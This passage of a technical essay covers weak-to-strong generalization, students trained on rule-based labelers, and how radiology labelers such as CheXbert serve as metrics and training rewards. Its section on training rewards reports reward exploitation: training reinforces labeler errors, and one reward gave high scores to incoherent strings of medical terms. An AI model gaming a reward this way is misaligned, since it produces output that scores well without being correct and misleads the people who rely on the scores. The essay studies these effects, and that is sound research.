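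The proof is geometric. The answers to all the items form a single point in space, with one coordinate per item, and the average squared difference between two sets of answers corresponds to the squared distance between their points. Training finds the permitted point closest to the labels, called a projection. Because the set of permitted points is convex and contains the truth, every point on the straight line from the student to the truth is also permitted. None of those points can be closer to the labels than the student is, so moving from the student towards the truth cannot reduce the distance to the labels. The angle at the student between the labels and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees.

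With an angle of exactly 90 degrees, Pythagoras' theorem makes the squared distance from labels to truth equal to the sum of the other two squared distances. With a wider angle it is larger still. Hence

labeler's error ≥ student's error + misfit

and moving the misfit to the other side gives the theorem.

The same argument works in algebra. Let g be the truth, s the student's answer and l the label for each item. Expanding (g − l)² as ((g − s) + (s − l))² and averaging gives

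labeler's error = student's error + misfit + 2 × average of (g − s)(s − l)

The last term cannot be negative. If it were, moving the student a small step towards the truth would bring it closer to the labels, but the student is already the closest permitted point.

Suppose the truth is 5 for each of three items, and the student must give the same answer to all of them. The labels are 4, 5 and 7, and the constant that fits them best is their mean, 5.33. The labeler's error is (1 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 1.67, and the misfit is (1.78 + 0.11 + 2.78) / 3 = 1.56. The student's error is 0.33² = 0.11, which equals 1.67 − 1.56. The student improved on the labeler because it could not reproduce the differences between the labels, which were all error.

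If the labels are 7, 7 and 7, the student predicts 7. The misfit is zero, but the student's error is 4, the same as the labeler's, because this student learns a consistent mistake as easily as the correct answer.

The improvement can also be larger than the misfit. A student limited to constants of at most 5.2 would output 5.2 when trained on the labels 4, 5 and 7. The theorem's upper bound on its error would be 0.09, but its actual error would be 0.04.

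### What happens when a condition fails

The table compares the two examples with three others, each of which breaks one condition.

| Case | Permitted answers | Truth | Labels | Student | Labeler's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | any constant | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 7 | 5.33 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 0.11 |
| All hold, but the student can copy the error | any constant | 5, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
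| Truth outside the set | any constant | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 7 | 5.33 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| Set not convex | only 5 or 8 | 5, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 7 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Badly trained student | any constant | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 7 | 9 | 1.67 | 15 | 16 |

When the truth lies outside the set, part of the misfit is correct information that the student could not learn. The labels, the student and the misfit are the same as in the first row, but training more than doubled the error. If the set is not convex, the student can overshoot the truth. It could have output 5, but it output 8 because 8 was closer to the labels.

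The badly trained student has by far the largest misfit and the largest error. Disagreement with the labels is evidence of improvement only if there is reason to think the student departed from them in the right direction. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to a teacher's outputs, one student's mathematics score fell from 55.87% to 5.85%. That student presumably disagreed with the original teacher on most questions.

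Li and Cai, whose two cases with identical outputs and opposite results show the same problem, give a formula that locates the missing information. For a single labeler, it comes down to

improvement = average of l² − average of s² − 2 × average of g(l − s)

The first two averages require only the labels and the student's answers, but the third requires the truth. In the first row of the table, the first two terms give 30 − 28.44 = 1.56 and the third is zero, so the improvement is 1.56. In the row with the truth outside the set, the first two terms are the same but the third is 2, so the improvement is −0.44. The third term is zero on every item where the student and the labeler agree, so, as with accuracy, experts need to judge only the items where they disagree to find out which is better.

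Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on 100 simulated tasks, with a labeler built on a two-layer network and a student built on an eight-layer one. The student's improvement over the labeler nearly equaled the misfit. When they swapped the networks, so that the labeler was the better model, the misfit instead measured how much accuracy the student lost. A larger student can also be the weaker model. When they kept the original arrangement but pretrained both networks on much less data, the same reversal occurred because the larger network learned the worse representation.

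They also used the theorem to choose among students that had learned from eight different labelers to predict properties of molecules. They subtracted each student's misfit from its labeler's error and picked the student with the lowest result. On two of three datasets, that student was the most accurate. But the method still needs reliable labels to measure each labeler's true error. The theorem's limit was also too low. On Lipop, one of the datasets where the method worked, all eight students' errors exceeded it by 0.04 to 0.17. A second version of the theorem allows for limited data and a truth slightly outside the set, but adds error terms.

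### From squared error to probabilities

Trainers usually score a student's probabilities by cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no label, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigned to the right answer, so it penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy. The proof uses Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that satisfy a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The family includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and serves as the misfit in the extended theorem.

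Ordinary training puts the labels first in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the extension requires the student's output first, which generally gives a different value. The extension also requires a convex set of students, which the usual final layer of a classifier does not provide. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore average the outputs of k such layers, and the possible shortfall in the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

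A rule-based labeler's all-or-nothing labels create another problem. When the divergence takes the student's output as its first argument, it is infinite for a label of exactly 0 or 1 unless the student gives exactly the same answer. Anyone using this method would first have to soften the labels, for example to 0.01 and 0.99. CheXpert++ used ordinary training anyway, so the theorem does not explain its improvement, and its misfit was very small.

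Mulgund and Pabbaraju warn that a lower loss does not guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose that three reports all describe a pneumothorax, and a labeler gives it probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01. With a cutoff of 0.5, the labeler is right on two of the three. A student that can give only one probability for all three reports would, under the theorem's form of training, give 0.20. Its average loss is 1.62, compared with 1.93 for the labeler, because it is less confidently wrong about the third report. The improvement of 0.31 equals the misfit, as the theorem states. But 0.20 is below the cutoff, so the student is wrong on all three reports.

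In experiments on four language datasets, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used the smallest GPT-2 model as the labeler and three larger versions as students. Every student had a lower loss than the labeler, and larger students had larger misfits and lower losses. However, the misfit was consistently larger than the improvement. One reason is that the students could not represent the truth exactly, since they made errors even after training on correct labels. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced the true labels with the best student they could train as the reference for scoring, the misfit and the improvement were much closer.

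*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, a 2025 paper, derives a related bound that does not require a convex set of students. The misfit between student and teacher still cannot replace expert labels, because checking whether a student can represent the truth requires some knowledge of the truth.

### Strong students and weaker teachers

Charikar and colleagues wanted to explain the results of Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. That team, at OpenAI, was interested in how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their main measure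 was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − labeler) / (student trained on correct answers − labeler)

If the labeler scores 60%, the student 70% and the student trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students outperformed their labelers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language datasets, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak labelers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the weakest labelers but over 40% when the labeler was nearly as strong as the student. When predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

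The students still copied many of the labeler's mistakes, and their rate of agreement with the labeler was often higher than the labeler's accuracy. But larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest labeler and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered on the language datasets rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the labeler fell, mainly on items where the labeler was wrong. The method helped little, and sometimes hurt, when the labeler and student were close in size.

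An experiment by Burns and colleagues is especially relevant to rule-based labelers because it varied the kind of error while keeping the labels equally accurate. It used simple classifiers that answered science questions from features that a language model had extracted. In the first version, the labeler used some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce all the labeler's mistakes, and it was hardly more accurate than the labeler. In the second version, they started with correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were as inaccurate as in the first. The student could not predict these errors, and it was much more accurate than its labels.

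A third version added random errors to the output of a labeler that the student could copy. The student was about as accurate as the labeler had been before this change. It removed the random errors but kept the labeler's own. A rule-based labeler resembles this copyable one, which fits the evidence that students trained on report labelers corrected some isolated mistakes but repeated the systematic ones.

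The large gains on language tasks may also depend on what the students already knew. Burns and colleagues note that their models had probably seen similar questions during pretraining, so they also tested students that had never seen category labels on photographs. The labeler was 56.6% accurate, the better student reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The better student thus closed 42% of the gap between the labeler and the model trained on correct labels, which suggests that prior exposure to the task is not the only explanation for the gains.

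### Limits found in later work

Theoretical work since 2023 has mostly explained such gains by giving the student some advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common ones: a greater capacity to represent the task, stronger or different constraints during training, and stopping before the student learns the labeler's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* finds that with such an advantage, in a model of two-layer networks, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. For other targets and stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

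A student filters out some of its teacher's errors but inherits others. For linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds much the same division between the two as Li and Cai. It adds that, to match its teacher, a student may have to give up correct information that the teacher cannot represent.

More labels from the same teacher can reduce the gain. Oh and colleagues trained a weak model on 500 images of handwritten digits, altered so that some digits were much fainter than others. They then used its labels to train a stronger model on 500 to 2,500 images. As they added images, the stronger model's advantage first grew and then shrank. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training a student for too long. It derives limits on the student's error that depend on the weak model's accuracy and on how well its probabilities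 match its actual error rate, so a good teacher still matters when the student is capable.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result. In its framework, a student trained on weak labels would not converge on the right answers even with unlimited data. Mixing the weak labels with another biased source generally does not solve the problem.

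These limits have led some researchers to avoid direct imitation. *Trust Functions* (2026) is motivated by the persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and those trained on correct ones, and tries to learn when to trust a weak teacher. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) assumes that copying a weaker model can damage abilities the student already has. It trains the student on the difference between a better and a worse small model, so that the student learns what made the better one improve without having to copy its overall level of performance.

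## Choosing what to optimise, what to report and which labeler to use

How closely a student should copy its labeler depends on how people will use the labels. If they need the labeler's own output, including its mistakes, the agreement rate is the right figure to optimise and report. But a high agreement target can rule out the best student when the labels need to be correct.

### When fidelity is the right target

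Agreement with the labeler is most clearly the right thing to optimise when a student will replace it in a working system. Suppose a hospital's software sends a report to a second reader whenever the labeler marks a pneumothorax, and the staff have planned their hours around how many reports it sends. If the labeler has become too slow, they need a student that flags the same reports. They should measure agreement on unseen reports separately for each finding and label, because an overall rate can hide large changes in rare labels. If the labeler marks a finding in 0.4% of reports, a student could miss half of those and still agree with it on 99.8% of all reports.

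Fidelity also keeps a series of figures comparable over time. Suppose the labeler marks edema in 8% of reports every month, although the true share is 10%. If the hospital switches in June to a student that is always right, recorded edema will rise by a quarter with no change in the patients. The figure to report here is the net change in the share of positives, because extra and missing positives cancel out in a count. The hospital can measure that change by running both programs on the same few months of reports. If the old reports still exist, it can instead relabel the whole series with the better program.

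Reproducing a published score requires the original labeler and the original way of averaging. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIVE, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. It gives four F1 scores for one set of drafts, all based on labels from CheXbert, the student that Smit and colleagues trained further on expert labels. The scores run from 0.437 to 0.652, depending on whether the average covers five findings or 14 and whether rare findings count as much as common ones. A score based on a more accurate labeler would not be comparable with any of these four.

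Finally, a rule can define the label. A study might enrol every patient whose report contains the word "pneumothorax", regardless of context. A program that searches for the word is then correct by definition and every disagreement is the student's error, so there is seldom a reason to train a student. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026), three language models grading news summaries disagreed even about how many sentences a summary had, which a short program can count exactly.

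### The case for keeping the rules

People can read a rule-based labeler, trace a wrong label to the rule that caused it, and change that rule. If the labeler assigns no label to "Heart is mildly enlarged", a programmer can add the missing phrase and rerun the collection the same day. A student that learned the same error from the old rules will keep making it until it is retrained on new labels, even after the rules are fixed, and nobody can be sure which other labels the retraining will change.

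Rules also apply the same convention every time, and users can find out what it is even if they dislike it. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had one model fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. Other programs then judged whether the checklist alone supported a sentence from a report. If the checklist left out pleural effusion, a rule-based program always counted effusion as absent. Eight language models varied widely in how they treated omissions. When the sentence denied a finding that the checklist left out, and the denial agreed with the label, one model accepted it 1% of the time and another 97%.

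Repairing the rules works best when a few of them cause most of the errors. It becomes harder as the remaining errors spread over many rare wordings, and a new rule can interfere with an old one, as the rule for "cannot exclude" did with the rules for denials. In the German study of intensive-care reports, 500 expert labels, which took about five and a half hours to produce, raised a student's F1 by 15 points over the rules. A team choosing between more rule-writing and an afternoon of expert labelling should compare the two on the same test reports.

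A rule-based labeler and a language model can be combined. Fink and colleagues kept every value their rules accepted and used a language model only for the fields the rules rejected. This suits templates, where rule failures are detectable. It suits free text less well, because a labeler can mark a removed catheter as present without flagging an error.

### Agreement targets when correctness is the aim

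The retrained CheXpert++ was right on 79.1% of the 540 expert-labelled sentences and its labeler on 71.6%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of them. A team that required 95% agreement on that set would have rejected the better program. A student that met this requirement could have been at most 76.6% accurate, and a 99% requirement would have lowered that limit to 72.6%. A perfect student would have failed both requirements, because it would have agreed with the labeler on only 71.6% of the sentences.

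How strict an agreement requirement is depends on the sample it is applied to. About 400 of the 540 sentences mention the finding, but mentions account for only about 9% of labels in ordinary reports. Suppose the retrained student's disagreements were all among those 400 sentences and equally common for every label. It would then disagree on at least 10% of mentions, or about 0.9% of labels in ordinary reports. On ordinary reports, it would easily pass a 95% requirement but fail a 99.5% one. A target that looks lenient on one sample can exclude a good student on another, so a target is hard to interpret without a description of the sample.

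The same problem arises when a team tries 20 settings and keeps the student that best matches the labeler. Held-back expert labels are a better basis for this choice, as they are for deciding when to stop training.

Agreement is still useful as a warning, since low agreement with a labeler known to be accurate suggests that the student is making errors. When agreement is low, it is sensible to have experts review some of the disagreements, because automatically rejecting the student could also discard one that had corrected a bad labeler's errors.

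### Labelers as metrics for drafted reports

Many programs now draft radiology reports from X-rays, and researchers commonly score the drafts with a labeler. They run it on the draft and on the radiologist's report for the same X-ray, then calculate an F1 score from the two sets of labels, so nobody has to read either report.

The labeler's mistakes can therefore affect the labels for both the draft and the radiologist's report. If both say "Heart is mildly enlarged", the CheXpert labeler leaves cardiomegaly blank for each, and the labels match. If the radiologist wrote that sentence and the draft says "cardiomegaly", the report's label is blank and the draft's is positive, so the draft's correct finding counts as a false positive. CheXbert handles that sentence correctly, so using it removes this particular error.

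Even perfect labels would omit which side of the chest a finding is on, how severe it is, whether it has changed since the last X-ray, and everything outside the 14 categories. A draft that puts an effusion on the wrong side gets the same label as one that puts it on the correct side. *ReEvalMed* (2025) describes CheXbert as valuable for extracting diseases but too shallow to judge subtle differences that matter clinically.

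Three recent comparisons measure how well CheXbert scores follow radiologists' error counts. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) used 200 candidate reports for 50 X-rays, in which six radiologists had already counted the errors, and 100 reports written by current models, in which two radiologists marked errors for the study. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) used 100 pairs of reports from another annotated set, and *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 624 candidate reports. The table compares CheXbert with GREEN, a metric in which a language model matches findings and counts clinically significant errors. The percentages are the share of report pairs that the metric ranked in the same order as the radiologists did, where guessing would give 50%. The correlations are positive if reports with higher scores tended to have fewer errors.

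| Comparison | CheXbert | GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues, reports on the same X-ray, false and missed findings combined | 59.3% | 73.9% |
| Schwartz and colleagues, model-written reports, missed findings (two readers) | 64.2%, 51.6% | 61.0%, 53.4% |
| Schwartz and colleagues, model-written reports, false findings (two readers) | 48.5%, 60.8% | 51.6%, 58.7% |
| *RadOT-Eval*, correlation with significant errors | 0.41 | 0.43 |
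| Xu and colleagues, correlation with significant errors | −0.07 | 0.18 |

The last row counts most against CheXbert, since reports with higher CheXbert scores had slightly more errors. But Xu and colleagues pooled reports on different X-rays for this figure, and an X-ray with many abnormalities gives a model more chances to make mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the length of the 200 candidate reports and the number of errors radiologists found in them. When Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing reports on the same X-ray, GREEN still came first, and CheXbert was not among the best three metrics.

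The favourable result in *RadOT-Eval* has a similar weakness, because it also ranks reports on different X-rays together. For errors of all kinds, CheXbert's correlation was 0.49, but a score that ignored the draft and used only a count from the radiologist's report reached 0.47. For significant errors, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.20, so CheXbert does capture something about the draft itself.

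On missed findings, CheXbert matched the first reader's order almost as well as the second reader did (64.2% against 65.6%), but it matched the second reader's order barely better than chance. A team with only one reader could therefore have reached either conclusion, depending on which reader it hired.

These results support using CheXbert scores to check whether a program mentions roughly the right diseases, but the scores are a poor basis for deciding which of two good drafts is better. Newer metrics compare such drafts more reliably. *RadMatch* (2026), which compares reports finding by finding, reached a correlation of 0.79 with radiologists' error counts on the same 200 reports, close to the 0.81 between experts.

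### Labelers as training rewards

Researchers can also use a labeler's score for a draft as a reward and train the drafting model to increase it. This was one reason for building CheXpert++, which supplies the gradients that the rules lack. The labeler's errors matter more when its score is a reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. For example, the CheXpert labeler marks "pneumonia is completely resolved" as positive for pneumonia. If the radiologist reported pneumonia, a draft with that sentence would receive full credit for stating the opposite. A student model that had learned the mistake would give the draft the same credit.

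Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, tried CheXpert F1 as the reward, and training consistently collapsed at an early stage. They attribute this to the score varying widely among four drafts for the same X-ray. The variation probably arises partly because a single word can change a label from negative to positive. Another reward, RadGraph F1, compares the medical terms in two reports and the relations between those terms. It gave high scores to incoherent strings of common medical words.

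Guo and colleagues chose BLEU-4, which rewards word sequences that the draft shares with the radiologist's report. Before training, BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 agreed 76% of the time on whether a draft was above or below its group's average, and the trained model's CheXpert F1 was 4.5% above the previous best. This is surprising because BLEU-4 matched radiologists' rankings no better than chance in the study by Schwartz and colleagues. The higher CheXpert F1 shows that the drafts' labels better matched those of the radiologists' reports, but not that radiologists would find fewer errors in the drafts.

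Other teams combine several rewards, and their results show that a metric's score depends strongly on whether the reward includes it. When *EditGRPO* (2025) rewarded a model only for two other metrics, its CheXbert F1 on a small public collection fell from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding a CheXbert score to the reward raised it to 6.1%, while the other metrics declined slightly. A rise in CheXbert F1 after training on CheXbert labels is therefore expected, and is weak evidence of better reports.

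A metric left out of the reward gives better evidence of improvement than one included in it. Huang and colleagues rewarded ARIVE partly for CheXbert and RadGraph scores, but not for GREEN. Training with this reward raised its CheXbert F1 from 0.550 to 0.603 and its GREEN score from 0.320 to 0.360, so the improvement was not confined to the metrics in the reward. ARIVE then outscored six other models on all seven automatic clinical measures, but in blinded grading by experts its reports were only "competitive" with those of the leading models.

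*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best case for metric rewards. Its reward combined five metrics, including one based on CheXbert and one in which a language model counts clinical errors. Four radiologists rated the resulting reports above those of three other models and found the fewest errors in them. Without the error count in the reward, errors per report fluctuated during training with no lasting improvement, even though the CheXbert-based metric remained. The error-counting metric was used both in the reward and to measure this result, so the radiologists' ratings are the stronger evidence. But the radiologists compared the finished model with other teams' models, not with versions trained on different rewards, so their ratings do not show how much the reward contributed.

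The size of a gain can also depend on which checker reads the output. Vosoughi and colleagues rewarded their checklist model whenever a checking model's verdict agreed with a CheXpert label. They measured how much more often a checker accepted a sentence for an X-ray that the sentence fitted than for a matched X-ray that it contradicted. The gain is the change in that difference. The table gives the gains in percentage points on 237 pairs of X-rays.

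| How the checker saw findings missing from the checklist | Checker used in training | Independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Entered as absent | 6.0 | 3.1 |

Neither checker measured a change distinguishable from chance, but the difference between the two changes is distinguishable, at 6.2 points (interval 2.0 to 10.5). During training, one checker had always seen missing findings entered as absent. Scoring the model with that checker in that format would have given roughly twice the gain that the independent checker measured. Vosoughi and colleagues scored everything against CheXpert labels, so even the independent checker's result does not measure errors in those labels.

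A report on a model trained this way should therefore include at least one metric that was not in the reward, state how it treats findings that nobody mentioned, and give the results of a blinded comparison by radiologists.

### When the reference changes the ranking

An imperfect reference matters less if it still ranks the candidates correctly. Two studies from 2026 tested whether the ranking holds by scoring the same systems against both program-made and human labels, and they got opposite results.

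*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways of asking a language model whether a reference text supports an answer. One design breaks the answer into claims and checks each against the reference. Another judges the answer as a whole, and a third breaks the reference into claims and checks that the answer covers them all. Zhang made most of the incomplete answers by keeping half of a full answer and labelling it "partially supported". Zhang then labelled 60 answers by hand. The table gives the number of correct verdicts for two of the three models tested.

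| Design | GPT-4.1, constructed labels | GPT-4.1, author's labels | Gemini Flash Lite, constructed labels | Gemini Flash Lite, author's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer | 49 | 54 | 48 | 55 |
| Answer as a whole | 50 | 53 | 50 | 53 |
| Claims in the reference | 56 | 51 | 55 | 52 |

The order reversed completely for all three models, although the two sets of labels agreed on 51 of the 60 answers, or 85%. In the other nine, the constructed label was "partially supported" and the author's was "supported". For example, one answer said when the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not when Congress passed it. That omission lowers the constructed label, while the author marked an answer "supported" if what it said was true.

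Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) had much worse silver labels in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*. They trained classifiers to identify a client's main need from a social worker's notes, using real notes, synthetic notes from their own pipeline, or notes that a language model wrote from a one-line prompt. A program had labelled the real notes used for testing, and on 250 of them its labels matched a human coder's only 68.8% of the time.

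| Training notes | F1 against silver labels (6,254 notes) | F1 against the human coder (250 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.528 | 0.598 |
| Synthetic, from the pipeline | 0.438 | 0.502 |
| Synthetic, from a one-line prompt | 0.267 | 0.388 |

The ranking stayed the same, and the pipeline's notes performed 83% as well as real notes when scored against the silver labels and 84% as well when scored against the coder's labels.

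The less accurate labels thus preserved the ranking and the more accurate ones reversed it, which is explained by which labels were wrong. As the proof in *K2P* implies, a disputed label can change a comparison only where the candidates give different answers. Zhang's nine disputed labels all concerned whether an incomplete answer deserves full marks, and the three designs differ mainly in how well they detect incompleteness. Each disputed answer could therefore take a point from one design and give it to another. With GPT-4.1, the design that checks the reference went from seven points ahead of the design that checks the answer to three behind. That is a swing of ten points, so at least five of the nine answers must have moved a point from the first design to the second.

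The silver labels for case notes had more errors, but these evidently did not favour one kind of training note enough to change the classifiers' ranking. The gaps between the classifiers were also large, partly because there were about 1,900 pipeline notes to train on and only 162 from the one-line prompt. With 162 of each, the pipeline led by only 0.295 to 0.269 on silver labels, and a much smaller bias could reverse that.

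Both human checks are weak evidence. Each relied on one person, and in Zhang's test the two designs that scored highest on the author's labels were only one or two answers apart. Lin and colleagues warn that their silver labels may favour the pipeline, because the same program produced both those labels and the statistics behind the pipeline's notes. The pipeline's lead over the one-line prompt was indeed smaller on the coder's labels (0.114) than on the silver labels (0.171), although the 250 notes may also have been an easier sample.

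Scoring a student against its labeler is closer to Zhang's case, because a student scores higher when it repeats the labeler's errors. Before trusting a ranking of students, an evaluator can have an expert label a sample of the items on which the students' labels differ.

### Language models as the reference

Using a language model as the labeler raises the same problems, and its mistakes may also be harder to notice because they are fluent. Chaganti trained a student model with 0.6 billion parameters on the outputs of a model with 8 billion parameters. The larger model had written a summary of each of 401 news articles and chosen labels for qualities such as urgency and tone. The student took 0.8 seconds per article, compared with 39 seconds for the larger model.

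Chaganti had three language models from other developers grade every summary against the full article, with no indication of which system had written it. Chaganti decided against scoring the student by how closely its answers matched the teacher's because this rewards mimicry. The student passed 75% of the checks, compared with 89% for the teacher and 56% for the same small model before training, so training closed 58% of the gap to the teacher.

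This design lets a student score above its teacher, and on urgency the student did, with 72% of labels correct against the teacher's 68%. But always answering "evergreen" would have scored about 74%, so the student had mostly learned which label was common. On how deeply an article covers its subject, the student scored 43%, well below the 56% a constant answer would have scored. These results, like those for CheXpert++, need to be compared with a constant guess.

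The result also depends on how much of the source text the graders see. When Chaganti showed them only the first 1,200 characters of each article, the student appeared to invent far more than it had, because the graders could not find the supporting passages. Similarly, an expert who reads only the impression section of an X-ray report could wrongly judge a label unsupported when the findings section supports it.

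Grading against the source removes the reward for copying the teacher, but the graders can still be wrong. Chaganti had no human labels, and treated the majority vote of the three graders as the correct category for each article, even though their agreement on depth was only 0.38. To test the graders, Chaganti paired 30 summaries with the wrong articles, and they rejected all 30. They can therefore notice gross errors, but they might still miss one invented detail in an otherwise accurate summary. A hospital that uses a language model to label reports still needs clinicians to check a sample of the labels against the reports.

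Agreement among students can help identify which items to check. Chaganti trained the student three times from different random starting points. When all three gave the same sentiment label, it was correct 78% of the time, compared with 50% when they differed. On depth, however, unanimous labels were slightly less accurate than split ones because the students had learned the same mistake.

### Matching the figure and the labeler to the purpose

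The table assumes that experts have time for a few hundred judgements. Experts comparing a student with its labeler should follow the blinded protocol, with separate samples of agreements and disagreements. "Fine-tuned student" means one trained first on the labeler's output and then on expert labels. If a team can get several thousand expert labels, it should also try a student trained on those alone, since the rules added almost nothing in the German study once there were 2,000 expert labels.

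| Purpose | Figure to report | Expert evidence needed | What to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a labeler in an existing system | Agreement on unseen text, by finding and label | None to show fidelity; a check of the labeler if nobody has made one | Student; the labeler if it is fast enough |
| Continue a data series | Net change in the share of positives while both programs run | None, unless the series must also be accurate | Labeler, or a student that leaves the share unchanged |
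| Reproduce a published score | The score, with labeler version, averaging method and treatment of blanks | None | The labeler used in the original work |
| Apply a rule that is the definition | Results on test cases with known answers | Agreement on the wording of the rule | Labeler |
| Choose between a labeler and a student trained only on its output | Corrections minus new errors, with an interval | Blinded judgements of a random sample of disagreements | Whichever is right more often; if they are close, the student for speed or probabilities, the labeler for easy repair |
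| Produce labels that are as correct as possible | Accuracy, precision and recall against experts, by finding | A random sample of agreements and disagreements, plus separate expert labels for training | Fine-tuned student; repaired rules if a few rules cause most errors |
| Compare programs that draft reports | Label F1 and a count of clinical errors, on the same X-rays | Radiologists' error counts on a sample | CheXbert or another fine-tuned student for the labels, with a second metric for errors |
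| Train a program that drafts reports | Scores on metrics left out of the reward | Blinded comparison of drafts by radiologists | Fine-tuned student as one of several rewards |
| Train a student on a language model's labels | Accuracy judged from the full source text, beside a constant guess | Expert labels for a random sample, made without seeing the model's answer | Student for the fields where it passes; the larger model or the experts for the rest |
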